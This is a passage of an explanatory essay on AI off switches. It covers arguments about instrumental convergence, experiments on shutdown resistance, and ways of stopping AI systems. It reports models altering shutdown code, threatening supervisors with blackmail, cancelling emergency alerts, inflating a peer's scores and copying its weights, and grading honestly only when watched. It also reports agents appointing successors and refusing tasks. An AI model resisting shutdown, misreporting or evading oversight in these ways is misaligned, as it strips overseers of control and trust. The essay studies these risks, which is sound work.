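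Newer AI agents come closer to meeting these requirements. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that companies want systems that complete tasks with many steps, and she argues that doing this reliably takes strong goal-direction. Even a short-lived goal can give a machine a reason to interfere, as the coffee robot has until it delivers the coffee. Language models also learn from text that describes off switches and how computers work. Developers are giving agents access to web browsers, robot limbs and ways to contact people. The agents in the July attack worked toward a goal for days and broke through computer defenses in their way, though these defenses were not off switches.

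It is harder to say whether training gives a system a goal in the sense the argument requires. A system may complete long tasks by following habits that worked in training, without comparing what would happen if it stayed on with what would happen if it were switched off. The coffee robot's calculation would then be a poor description of how the system chooses. But one of those habits might be to get around obstacles, and the system could treat a shutdown as another obstacle.

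Human Progress proposes that developers write limits into the goal, such as pursuing a task only while the system is running and subject to further instructions. This might work, depending on how the system values being switched off. If it assigns that outcome a value of 0, the coffee robot's calculation does not change. If it does not compare running with being off, its preferences violate completeness. The essay also suggests setting the reward to zero whenever a system resists shutdown. That penalty would teach a system to avoid only the kinds of resistance that its trainers notice.

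### Whether most goals favor staying switched on

Several philosophers accept that staying switched on would often be useful but doubt that a machine would therefore pursue it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. The coffee robot does weigh the drawbacks of disabling its switch, but the figure of 0.01 for them is only an assumption. Gallow also warns against assuming that the drawbacks will be small for a more intelligent machine, since a drawback is whatever the machine does not want.

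To test instrumental convergence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favor either. Gallow therefore would not give better than even odds that the agent will choose to promote its own survival. But he does find that random desires favor acts that leave less to chance, keep the agent's present desires, or leave more choices for later. Survival usually leaves more choices, but having more choices also makes the future less predictable. When a reader described a decision in which these two tendencies conflicted, Gallow replied that he had "no idea" which would be stronger.

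In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so its only prospect is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives could get the same prospect by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Survival is therefore never worse than destruction, and for many goals it is better. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a larger set of options than a smaller set contained in it.

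Tarsney and Gallow seem to disagree partly about what it means to do nothing. Tarsney treats surviving but doing nothing as equivalent to being destroyed, which he admits is a simplification. In the decisions Gallow regards as realistic, different acts always have different outcomes, and the agent may care about the difference. Tarsney also concedes that most real choices close off some options while opening others, and his proof does not rank many of these. The proof predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and is of rather little help to an operator who wants to know whether a delivery robot will tamper with its switch.

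Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a different proof in 2021, based on counting. Suppose a machine can either be switched off or stay on and enter one of two rooms. These three outcomes can be ranked in six ways. Being switched off ranks first in two of them, and staying on ranks first in the other four. With more rooms, staying on ranks first in a larger share of the rankings.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count depends on how one describes being switched off. Suppose a designer replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a set of twenty harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. With still only two rooms, the best state is in Dreamland in 20 out of 22 cases. Either the problem has an easy solution, or an intelligent machine would see that all these states are much alike, in which case counting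 them does little to predict what it will do. Thorstad adds that training does not shuffle values at random. A person could commit many different crimes against an old woman crossing the street, but the number of possible crimes does not make someone with a decent upbringing more likely to commit one.

This is a good objection to predicting behavior by counting goals, but Thorstad is mainly disputing the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He compares this to robbing a bank, which most people would not do even though money is useful, because they also care about other people and the law. Premise 5 can fail because of something much smaller, since a machine that would balk at seizing power might still skip a report about a corroded contact.

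Thorstad also suggests that language models understand human values well enough to avoid absurd means. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. But a system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a task to finish.

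Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. An action promotes the goal of delivering coffee if it makes delivery more likely. It is less clear whether staying switched on would promote the goal of being a considerate assistant, since such an assistant might stop when asked.

People may also press an off switch because they want to retrain the machine with a different goal. Bostrom thought a machine would have a reason to resist this, because after retraining it would no longer work toward its present goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine has one less reason to interfere with its off switch. The coffee robot would still have its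 reason, because it cannot deliver coffee while switched off.

Random goals are probably the wrong model for a machine that a company trains to finish tasks, which limits how reassuring Gallow's result is and how alarming Turner's is. If training works as intended, the machine will have a goal like the coffee robot's, and staying switched on will help it achieve that goal. Training could also teach the machine to accept being stopped, and the coffee example does not show which influence would be stronger. *The Veto Variable*, which defends instrumental convergence, concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what a machine will do. The size depends on what a particular system has learned, which developers cannot yet reliably read from its weights.

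## What shutdown experiments on current AI systems found

Researchers have tried to measure how readily current AI systems interfere with their off switches. They give a language model a task, let it find out that a shutdown is coming, and count how often it interferes.

### The robot dog with a red button

One experiment comes close to what people probably picture when they make the off-switch claim. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an early 2026 technical report from the independent AI safety organization Palisade Research, describes a language model controlling a robot dog. The model received images from the robot's camera and issued movement commands. Palisade told it to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down on its next action. After the camera showed a person pressing the button,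 the model sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing code that the shutdown depended on.

The model interfered with shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result) is wide for the physical robot, from about 7% to 65%. For the simulation it runs from about 42% to 62%, so both results could reflect the same underlying rate. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made interference less common but did not eliminate it in the simulation.

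All three premises about people held in the physical trials, but the model sometimes interfered with the shutdown anyway. A routine test might well have exposed this, because pressing the off switch prompted the interference.

However, the robot dog's button worked through code that the model could change, unlike a factory emergency stop. The result is therefore evidence about robots with this kind of switch. A button with its own circuit could have stopped the dog whatever the model did to the code.

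### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Palisade's experiments without a robot were much larger. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. In each trial, a model had to solve a list of simple math problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer, which would leave the list unfinished. The researchers counted a trial as interference if the model got around the shutdown and carried on with the remaining problems.

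Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives rates of 88% to 95% for the three most capable models, which were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. He does not find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to regard the shutdown as more than an interruption. (For o3, News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives 79 of 100 trials, probably from an earlier version of the experiment.)

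The trials that included an instruction to allow the shutdown are more informative. When the researchers put the instruction in the user prompt, the message that sets the task, interference fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's behavior depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position. In the table, the rates for trials with no instruction and for trials with the instruction in the system prompt come from News Ghana, and the others come from Thorstad.

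| Instruction to Grok 4 | Rate of interference |
|---|---:|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown (user prompt) | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task (user prompt) | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over every other instruction (user prompt) | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (system prompt) | 97% |

Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown mattered even if the task remained unfinished hardly reduced its interference. Ranking the shutdown above everything else reduced it greatly, but Grok 4 still interfered with 2% of shutdowns.

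The system prompt holds instructions that a model receives before any message from a user. Companies use it for rules that should apply in every conversation, so it is the obvious place for a rule about accepting shutdown. Yet Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models consistently obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. Perhaps the models treated the task, which came later in the user prompt, as overriding the earlier rule, but this is only a guess. The 97% rate has a confidence interval of 96% to 98%, so a small sample does not explain it.

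According to a press summary of Palisade's research, reposted in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Barry, 2025), models also interfered more with shutdown when they were told that they would never run again. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on this.

### Whether unclear instructions explain the interference

A model that keeps a computer running to finish some arithmetic may be trying to preserve itself, or it may have misjudged which of two instructions mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that unclear priorities are the better explanation. DeepMind researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through a close copy of the math task 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

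| Condition | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---:|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| No ranking of instructions, but shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

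The 7% figure makes the model look less compliant than it was, because DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that triggered the shutdown. A model that first saved its results or submitted its answers early counted as noncompliant, even if it then accepted the shutdown. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

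Gemini did not resist when it faced deletion and replacement, and it stopped resisting once it had finished its work. If it had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted in both cases. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under these conditions, in samples of 500 runs.

Gemini's written reasoning supports DeepMind's explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply despite being instructed to, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge in 33% of the noncompliant runs without an instruction to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number with one. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

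DeepMind's clearest prompt both ranked shutdown above all other instructions and told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining the procedure rather than from giving shutdown priority.

Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 such runs. DeepMind acknowledges that the behavior might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment.

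Palisade had meanwhile clarified its own instructions and found that some interference remained. Google DeepMind then ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, where they worked less well than DeepMind's own. DeepMind took this as further evidence that the behavior depends on wording. That is a fair reading, but it should worry anyone who plans to rely on wording, because both groups tried to write an instruction that no model could misunderstand and only DeepMind succeeded.

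BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, published an independent check in which a participant in a one-week research sprint ran Palisade's code on o4-mini 100 times per condition. With an instruction in the system prompt to allow shutdown, the model interfered in about 15% of runs, compared with the 23.4% Palisade had reported. With prompts based on DeepMind's, it never interfered. If the true rate had still been 15%, the probability of 100 runs without interference would have been less than one in ten million. But the check covered only one model and one type of shutdown.

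In the comments on DeepMind's post, a reader objected that the results show only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to the benefits of staying on. The reader argued that a developer can forbid interference with the off switch but cannot forbid in advance every other harmful act that would help a system reach its goal. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a model may have a reason to avoid one shutdown, because it would interrupt a task, without having a general tendency to preserve itself.

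The coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown only until it has delivered the coffee. Gemini's behavior fits this pattern well, including its full compliance after it had submitted its answers. DeepMind's results therefore count against a survival drive in these models, but the main argument for expecting AI systems to interfere with shutdown does not depend on one. The results also give some idea of how strong the reason is, since a clear instruction outweighed it.

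Thorstad thinks Palisade's results give little reason to expect systems to resist shutdown when their actions are about to cause a catastrophe. He points out that the task could not cause serious harm and that the results come from one study of one task. He adds that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that DeepMind's instructions eliminated it in the models DeepMind tested.

Thorstad's point about Grok 4 holds only for tests in which the instruction to allow shutdown was in the user prompt. With no such instruction, o3 and GPT-5 interfered about as often as Grok 4, and o4-mini interfered fairly often when the instruction was in the system prompt. Thorstad has a stronger case when he refuses to use a math exercise to predict how AI systems would behave in a catastrophe.

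One of DeepMind's conditions included a warning about deletion and replacement, which DeepMind saw as raising the stakes. Thorstad instead describes the warning as telling the model why it was being shut down. If the model took it that way, the condition was a weaker test for a survival drive than DeepMind intended, because a sensible reason could have made the model more willing to comply.

### Threats against the people in charge

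A model can also resist shutdown by leaving the switch alone and pressuring the person who controls it. Thorstad recounts a test that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Claude had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. According to News Ghana, Claude Opus 4 openly made such threats in about 84% of trials.

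Anthropic also tested 16 models from several companies. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. It then faced a situation in which it could achieve the goal or avoid shutdown only through misconduct. The most powerful models very often attempted crimes, at least when they had reason to think ethical alternatives would not work.

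In the most extreme version, an executive who intended to shut down the model was in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. News Ghana reports that the models canceled it in about 60% of trials on average, and that DeepSeek R1 did so in 94%.

These rates apply to models with few acceptable options left, and they don't measure how often a model would end up in that position. The prompts also seem to have mattered a great deal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier findings of blackmail and covert resistance. The researchers traced this behavior largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its original goal. Without such language, the risk dropped to almost nothing, and the researchers noted that companies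 almost never use such language in their own prompts. This is consistent with the math experiments, in which models interfered less when the prompt made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the task.

Language models may choose a harmful action even when the threatened shutdown is brief. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a fictional scenario in which the goal is to avoid being offline for ten minutes. A language model had to choose between a harmless action and passing confidential model weights to an unauthorized outsider. Averaged over ten versions of the prompt, the model gave the harmful answer a probability of 0.84. Choosing an answer from a short list is very different from carrying out a theft. Staying online was also the goal set by the scenario, so the example does not show that the model valued staying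 online for its own sake.

### Models that protect other models

Companies increasingly assign AI agents to supervise other agents, and a supervising agent may have to recommend or carry out a shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published in spring 2026, Potter and other computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would do this faithfully.

As Kahn describes the experiment, the researchers placed seven models in a fictional AI company: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese companies. Each model had to evaluate another model or manage the files that contained that model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, which nobody had asked the models to prevent.

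All seven models interfered at significant rates, and their methods undermine different premises of the off-switch claim. Some inflated the other model's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, so the operators would not know that it needed stopping (premise 2). Some disabled the shutdown mechanism (premise 5). Others copied the other model's weights to a different server, where they would survive if the original was shut down (premise 6).

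Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials. The models also protected peers they had worked badly with, though less strongly.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. It sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. This is still resistance, but the user knows about it and can give the job to someone else. Some models pose a worse problem for testing because they graded accurately when they believed people were watching and interfered when they believed nobody was.

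The presence of a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a peer, and in 1% when it did not. Testing a model alone could therefore badly underestimate how often it would disable its shutdown mechanism in a group.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The prompts did not stress the importance of the assigned task, so DeepMind's explanation for the blackmail results does not easily apply here. *I'm sorry Hal I can't say that* (2026), a page on a Duke University site, mentions two possible explanations. Models may have absorbed human attitudes to loyalty and survival from their training text, or they may have learned to avoid causing harm and come to count deleting another AI system as harm. If the second is correct,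 making a model more considerate could make it a less reliable supervisor.

Kahn suggests a more specific influence on Claude, the document that sets out how it should behave. The document mentions that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models, and Claude might infer from this that preventing deletion matters. However, the document does not tell Claude to protect other models, and its influence on Claude would not explain the behavior of the models from other companies.

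A larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed in September 2026. Financial Express reports that Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether agents would interfere with another agent's shutdown. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

The researchers, from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, deliberately gave the agents no task that a shutdown would interrupt. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade publication's account, the agents only had to examine their surroundings. The rate of interference then varied with the circumstances:

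- It rose when the shutdown seemed more final and when more agents took part.
- It fell, but not to zero, when the researchers explicitly prohibited interference.
- It fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.
- It fell considerably when the setting presented shutdown as routine.
- It fell almost to zero when the agents had an unrelated task, but rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown.

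The coffee robot's reasoning cannot easily explain these results, because the agents had no task that a shutdown would keep them from finishing. But an agent with nothing to do except look around may take a shutdown script to be its task, much as Gemini suspected a puzzle in the math task. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that nudges like this can produce interesting behavior that reveals little about a model's motives. Interference nearly disappeared when the agents had other work, which fits this interpretation. The lower rate for strangers fits it less well, since a stranger's shutdown should be just as noticeable.

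Interference became less common when agents had an unrelated task, which is reassuring for most uses of AI agents because they normally have work to do. But it became more common again when the task involved the shutdown, which is a concern for agents whose job is to switch off other agents. etailment similarly concludes that an off switch becomes less dependable when a company delegates monitoring or shutdown to AI agents. The risk should be lower if the shutdown is routine and the agent carrying it out has no history with its target, but those conditions fit a scheduled test better than an emergency.

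### Evidence from systems in ordinary use

Nearly all of these results come from situations that researchers built to make interference possible. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz team also ran its weight-copying scenario, still as an experiment, in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to build working agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the other model's weights there too.

Reports from actual use contain much less evidence of such behavior. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that when Anthropic published its tests on 16 models in 2025, it said it had not seen such behavior in deployed versions of Claude. The article also describes a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 cases, about 1 in 260, in which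 a system departed from its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. This category is much broader than interference with an off switch, so the figure does not show how often such interference happens.

Financial Express cautions that the study by Knecht and colleagues does not show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown. None of the other experiments shows a system in ordinary use defeating a real off switch either. The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because people rarely need to stop a deployed system when doing so would interfere with its task. If a system had covertly sabotaged its off switch, people might not find out until they needed to use it.

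## Where the switch sits and what keeps running after it is pressed

Shutting down a model achieves little if its weights have already been copied to another server, as happened in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments. Whether stopping the machine stops the harm (premise 6) depends on which part of the system the switch controls and on what the system has already started elsewhere.

### Robots, remote models and agents without bodies

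Pressing the off switch is most effective when a robot carries its own computer, because everything that needs stopping is in one place. Even then, an emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors but leaves the computer on so that staff can read its error messages. If the computer has a wireless connection, its program can keep sending messages until somebody opens the main breaker or disconnects the battery. Physical effects can also continue after the robot stops. A cooking robot that stops halfway leaves a pan on a hot stove, and a drone that loses power above a crowd falls onto the people below.

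Other robots take their instructions from a model in a data center, because the largest language models need more computing power than a robot can carry. A hard-wired button on such a robot stops its body but not the model. If the model controls 50 robots, the other 49 keep working. Shutting down the model cuts off instructions to all 50, but what each robot does next depends on its own software. It may halt when it loses contact, or it may repeat its last instruction and keep walking, even down a flight of stairs.

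The person closest to the danger may also have no switch. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account on the system.

A software agent consists of a model that produces text and an ordinary program that carries out the requests in the text. As Perez points out, a model that "sends" an email only writes a request, and the program that holds the password sends it. An operator can therefore stop the agent by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model writes. This is a good argument for the off-switch claim as long as the operator controls every means by which the agent can act. In July, however, OpenAI's agents were using credentials stolen from Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not have revoked by itself.

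Stopping an agent also does not cancel what it has already arranged. Suppose by noon an agent has scheduled a bank payment for 3 p.m., asked another company's agent to order parts, and emailed 200 customers. An operator who stops it at 12:05 still has to find and cancel the payment and the order, and cannot recall the emails. Agents can also hand over their own work. According to Globaia, which keeps a record of AI incidents, the agents in the July attack passed on hundreds of work assignments, and one appointed a successor as its run ended.

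Copies also make an AI harder to stop, because one left running may be enough to continue the work. If 200 copies are running and a stop command has an independent 99% chance of reaching each, it has only a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of reaching them all. A provider is much more likely to stop them all by cutting a connection they share, but this won't stop a copy that no longer needs that connection.

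In some settings, stopping an AI system is dangerous. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. If an AI system ran such a plant, its off switch would need to hand control to something else before stopping the system. Even a safe stop may leave people without a service they need. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover.

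### From a single chip to a user account

An AI system depends on chips, networks and accounts that often belong to different companies, so people can interrupt it in several places. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call these places intervention levels in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. They need not be the system's developer or owner.

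The table's narrow and broad actions on chips and networks are CSET's examples. The last row and the likely owners are based on how companies usually sell AI services.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data center | Data center operator |
| Networks | Block one internet address | Cut connections among many addresses | Internet or hosting company |
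| User access | Close one customer's account | Withdraw a model from everyone | Model developer or cloud company |

A narrow action spares other users but is easier to get around. Disconnecting one chip may only move the work to another. Disconnecting the whole data center also stops every unrelated program in the building, which might include a hospital's records system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a measure between these extremes, limiting the links between chips, which could hold back the largest models without affecting smaller jobs. A network block leaves the model running but keeps it from reaching anything beyond the block. Closing an account stops one user but leaves the model available to the rest.

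The business that uses an AI system often has the least power to switch it off. An interviewee told TechTarget that companies want a way to stop a hosted system that goes wrong, because they cannot unplug something that does not run on their premises.

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the right level depends on the incident. Blocking an address or restricting access may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, with more coordination between the parties that control them. Even that may not be enough, since researchers do not yet know, according to Axios, whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

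Before anyone orders a shutdown, as some bills would let officials do, someone has to work out the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. In July, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and before then nobody could have told a data center operator what to disconnect.

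### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic withdrew two of its newest models from all users in June 2026, which is probably the clearest demonstration so far that a company can switch off a widely used AI system. It had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was the public version with strong safeguards, and a small group of organizations used Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to defend computer systems. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities.

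Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and failed, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

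CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. CSET describes the government as wanting a fairly narrow action when the company could take only a broad one.

Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the cutoff with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The switch took effect for his account within about a minute, so nearly all the delay came before anyone used it. A delay of several hours may be acceptable for a disputed weakness in a model's safeguards, but it would be far too long if agents were already breaking into another company's computers.

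The shutdown was abrupt for users and lasted almost three weeks, until July 1. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report, says Anthropic told developers that running Fable sessions would end in errors, requests from other companies' software would fail, and new sessions would use the customer's default model or the older Opus 4.8. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers. The disruption would have been much worse without Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout.

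The lasting drawback was smaller. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new safety filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

A cooperating provider can therefore switch off a hosted model worldwide, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This supports the off-switch claim against the view that widely used models are already impossible to stop. But the case was easy because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to obey the order, and there is no report that either model interfered. Anthropic had also declined to act on the informal requests, so control depended on legal authority as well as on the switch.

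It is less clear that the shutdown removed the danger that prompted it. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the report's one example of exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of the government's concern. If Anthropic is right, the mechanism worked but premise 6 largely failed, because anyone who wanted the same help could have used another model.

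### Models that anyone can download

One of those other models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which lets people download the weights of many of its models. A government can order a developer to stop offering such a model, and the developer can shut down its own service, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Some of these models are small enough to run on ordinary computers. By November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with about 27 billion weights, on his laptop. If each weight takes four bits, a common level of compression, the file is about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

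Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off their own copy. The off-switch claim may therefore hold for a person when the model on their laptop misbehaves, but it does not hold for the public, because no one can stop all the copies and a criminal does not want to stop theirs. The largest downloadable models are somewhat easier to control because they need many expensive chips. Cloud companies can refuse to run them, but an organization with its own data center can run them anyway.

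### Keeping the switch out of the machine's reach

An off switch can sit where the machine's software cannot reach it, unlike the button on Palisade's robot dog. The simplest way to do this is with a hard-wired circuit, like the emergency stop on a factory robot.

Such a circuit controls only the equipment connected to it, so it would stop a robot but leave a remote model running. A robot with hands could also damage the wiring. And many modern safety systems include software that attackers can change. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and they found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. People carried out this sabotage, but a capable AI system with access to the same controllers could presumably attempt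 it too.

A dead-man arrangement stops the machine unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. On a factory robot, for example, the arm stops when the operator lets go of the enabling device. For a software agent, the operator could issue passwords that expire every hour and have a separate computer check the time. An agent could defeat an ordinary switch by cutting the operator's connection, but under this arrangement it would stop once its password expired. To keep running, it would have to forge the permission, steal it or persuade someone to grant it.

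A short renewal period limits how long a machine can run after people withdraw permission, but it produces more needless stops. If one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident, renewing every hour (8,760 times a year) causes about one needless stop a year, while renewing every minute (525,600 times) causes about 53. Operators who tire of these stops may automate the renewal, and the machine will then run until someone notices a problem, just as it would with an ordinary switch. Even a careful operator renews permission if nothing seems wrong. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the hacking test on June 27 would probably have renewed its permission.

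Chip licenses apply the same idea to hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested "operating licenses" for advanced AI chips. Data centers would have to renew license keys periodically to keep their chips unlocked, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024). HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar design by another group, in which an extra processor holds a cryptographic certificate that a regulator updates or revokes. The chip could also disable itself if someone tampered with it.

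Similar technology is already in use. CNAS (2024) points out that iPhone hardware prevents people from installing unauthorized apps, and that Google uses hardware to check remotely that its data center chips have not been compromised. A license could also restrict downloaded models, since they need chips to run, and a regulator would not need the cooperation of whoever had the file.

The license would not cover older chips without the mechanism, such as the one in a laptop that someone already owns. The mechanism also could not single out a dangerous program, so a lapsed license would stop every program on the chip. The regulator would have to find out which chips were running the dangerous program, then wait for their current licenses to expire unless it could revoke them early. With a 30-day license, the wait could be almost a month.

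Chip licenses would also be a valuable target for attackers. An attacker who stole the key for issuing licenses could keep forbidden systems running, and one who blocked renewals could shut down data centers across a country. HotHardware warns of hackers and adds that a repressive government could use the mechanism against projects it disliked. Other countries might also not want to depend on the license issuer. Lawfare describes a similar dependence in existing cloud services, which may run on American chips, software or updates even when their owners are European. After the Fable shutdown interrupted service in Britain, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the shutdown raised the issue of technological sovereignty.

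Misuse is a problem for simple switches too, and preventing it conflicts with making them prominent. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority did not advertise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A switch that relies on an AI agent to obey a command can be easier to misuse than a button. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. Requiring a password would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a bystander from shutting the agent down in a real emergency.

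### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez examined how often anyone stopped AI systems that were causing harm, using reports from the public AI Incident Database. He had two language models from rival companies separately classify 1,400 incidents, then resolved their disagreements under rules he had set in advance. After excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, he had 1,213 incidents.

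No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents, about 80%. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. Perez counted a stop as available if someone could have activated it by pressing a switch or invoking a legal power. In the other 632, no stop existed, though one was possible in principle. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible.

People can leave even an obvious switch unused. In February 2026 a man's shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

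Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies withdrawing products, agencies or courts issuing orders, and platforms or cloud providers cutting off service. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete.

The 80% figure is a poor guide to how reliable off switches are. The database collects things that went wrong, and people are less likely to report a stop that prevented harm. The classifications are also uncertain, since the two models gave the same answer on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents.

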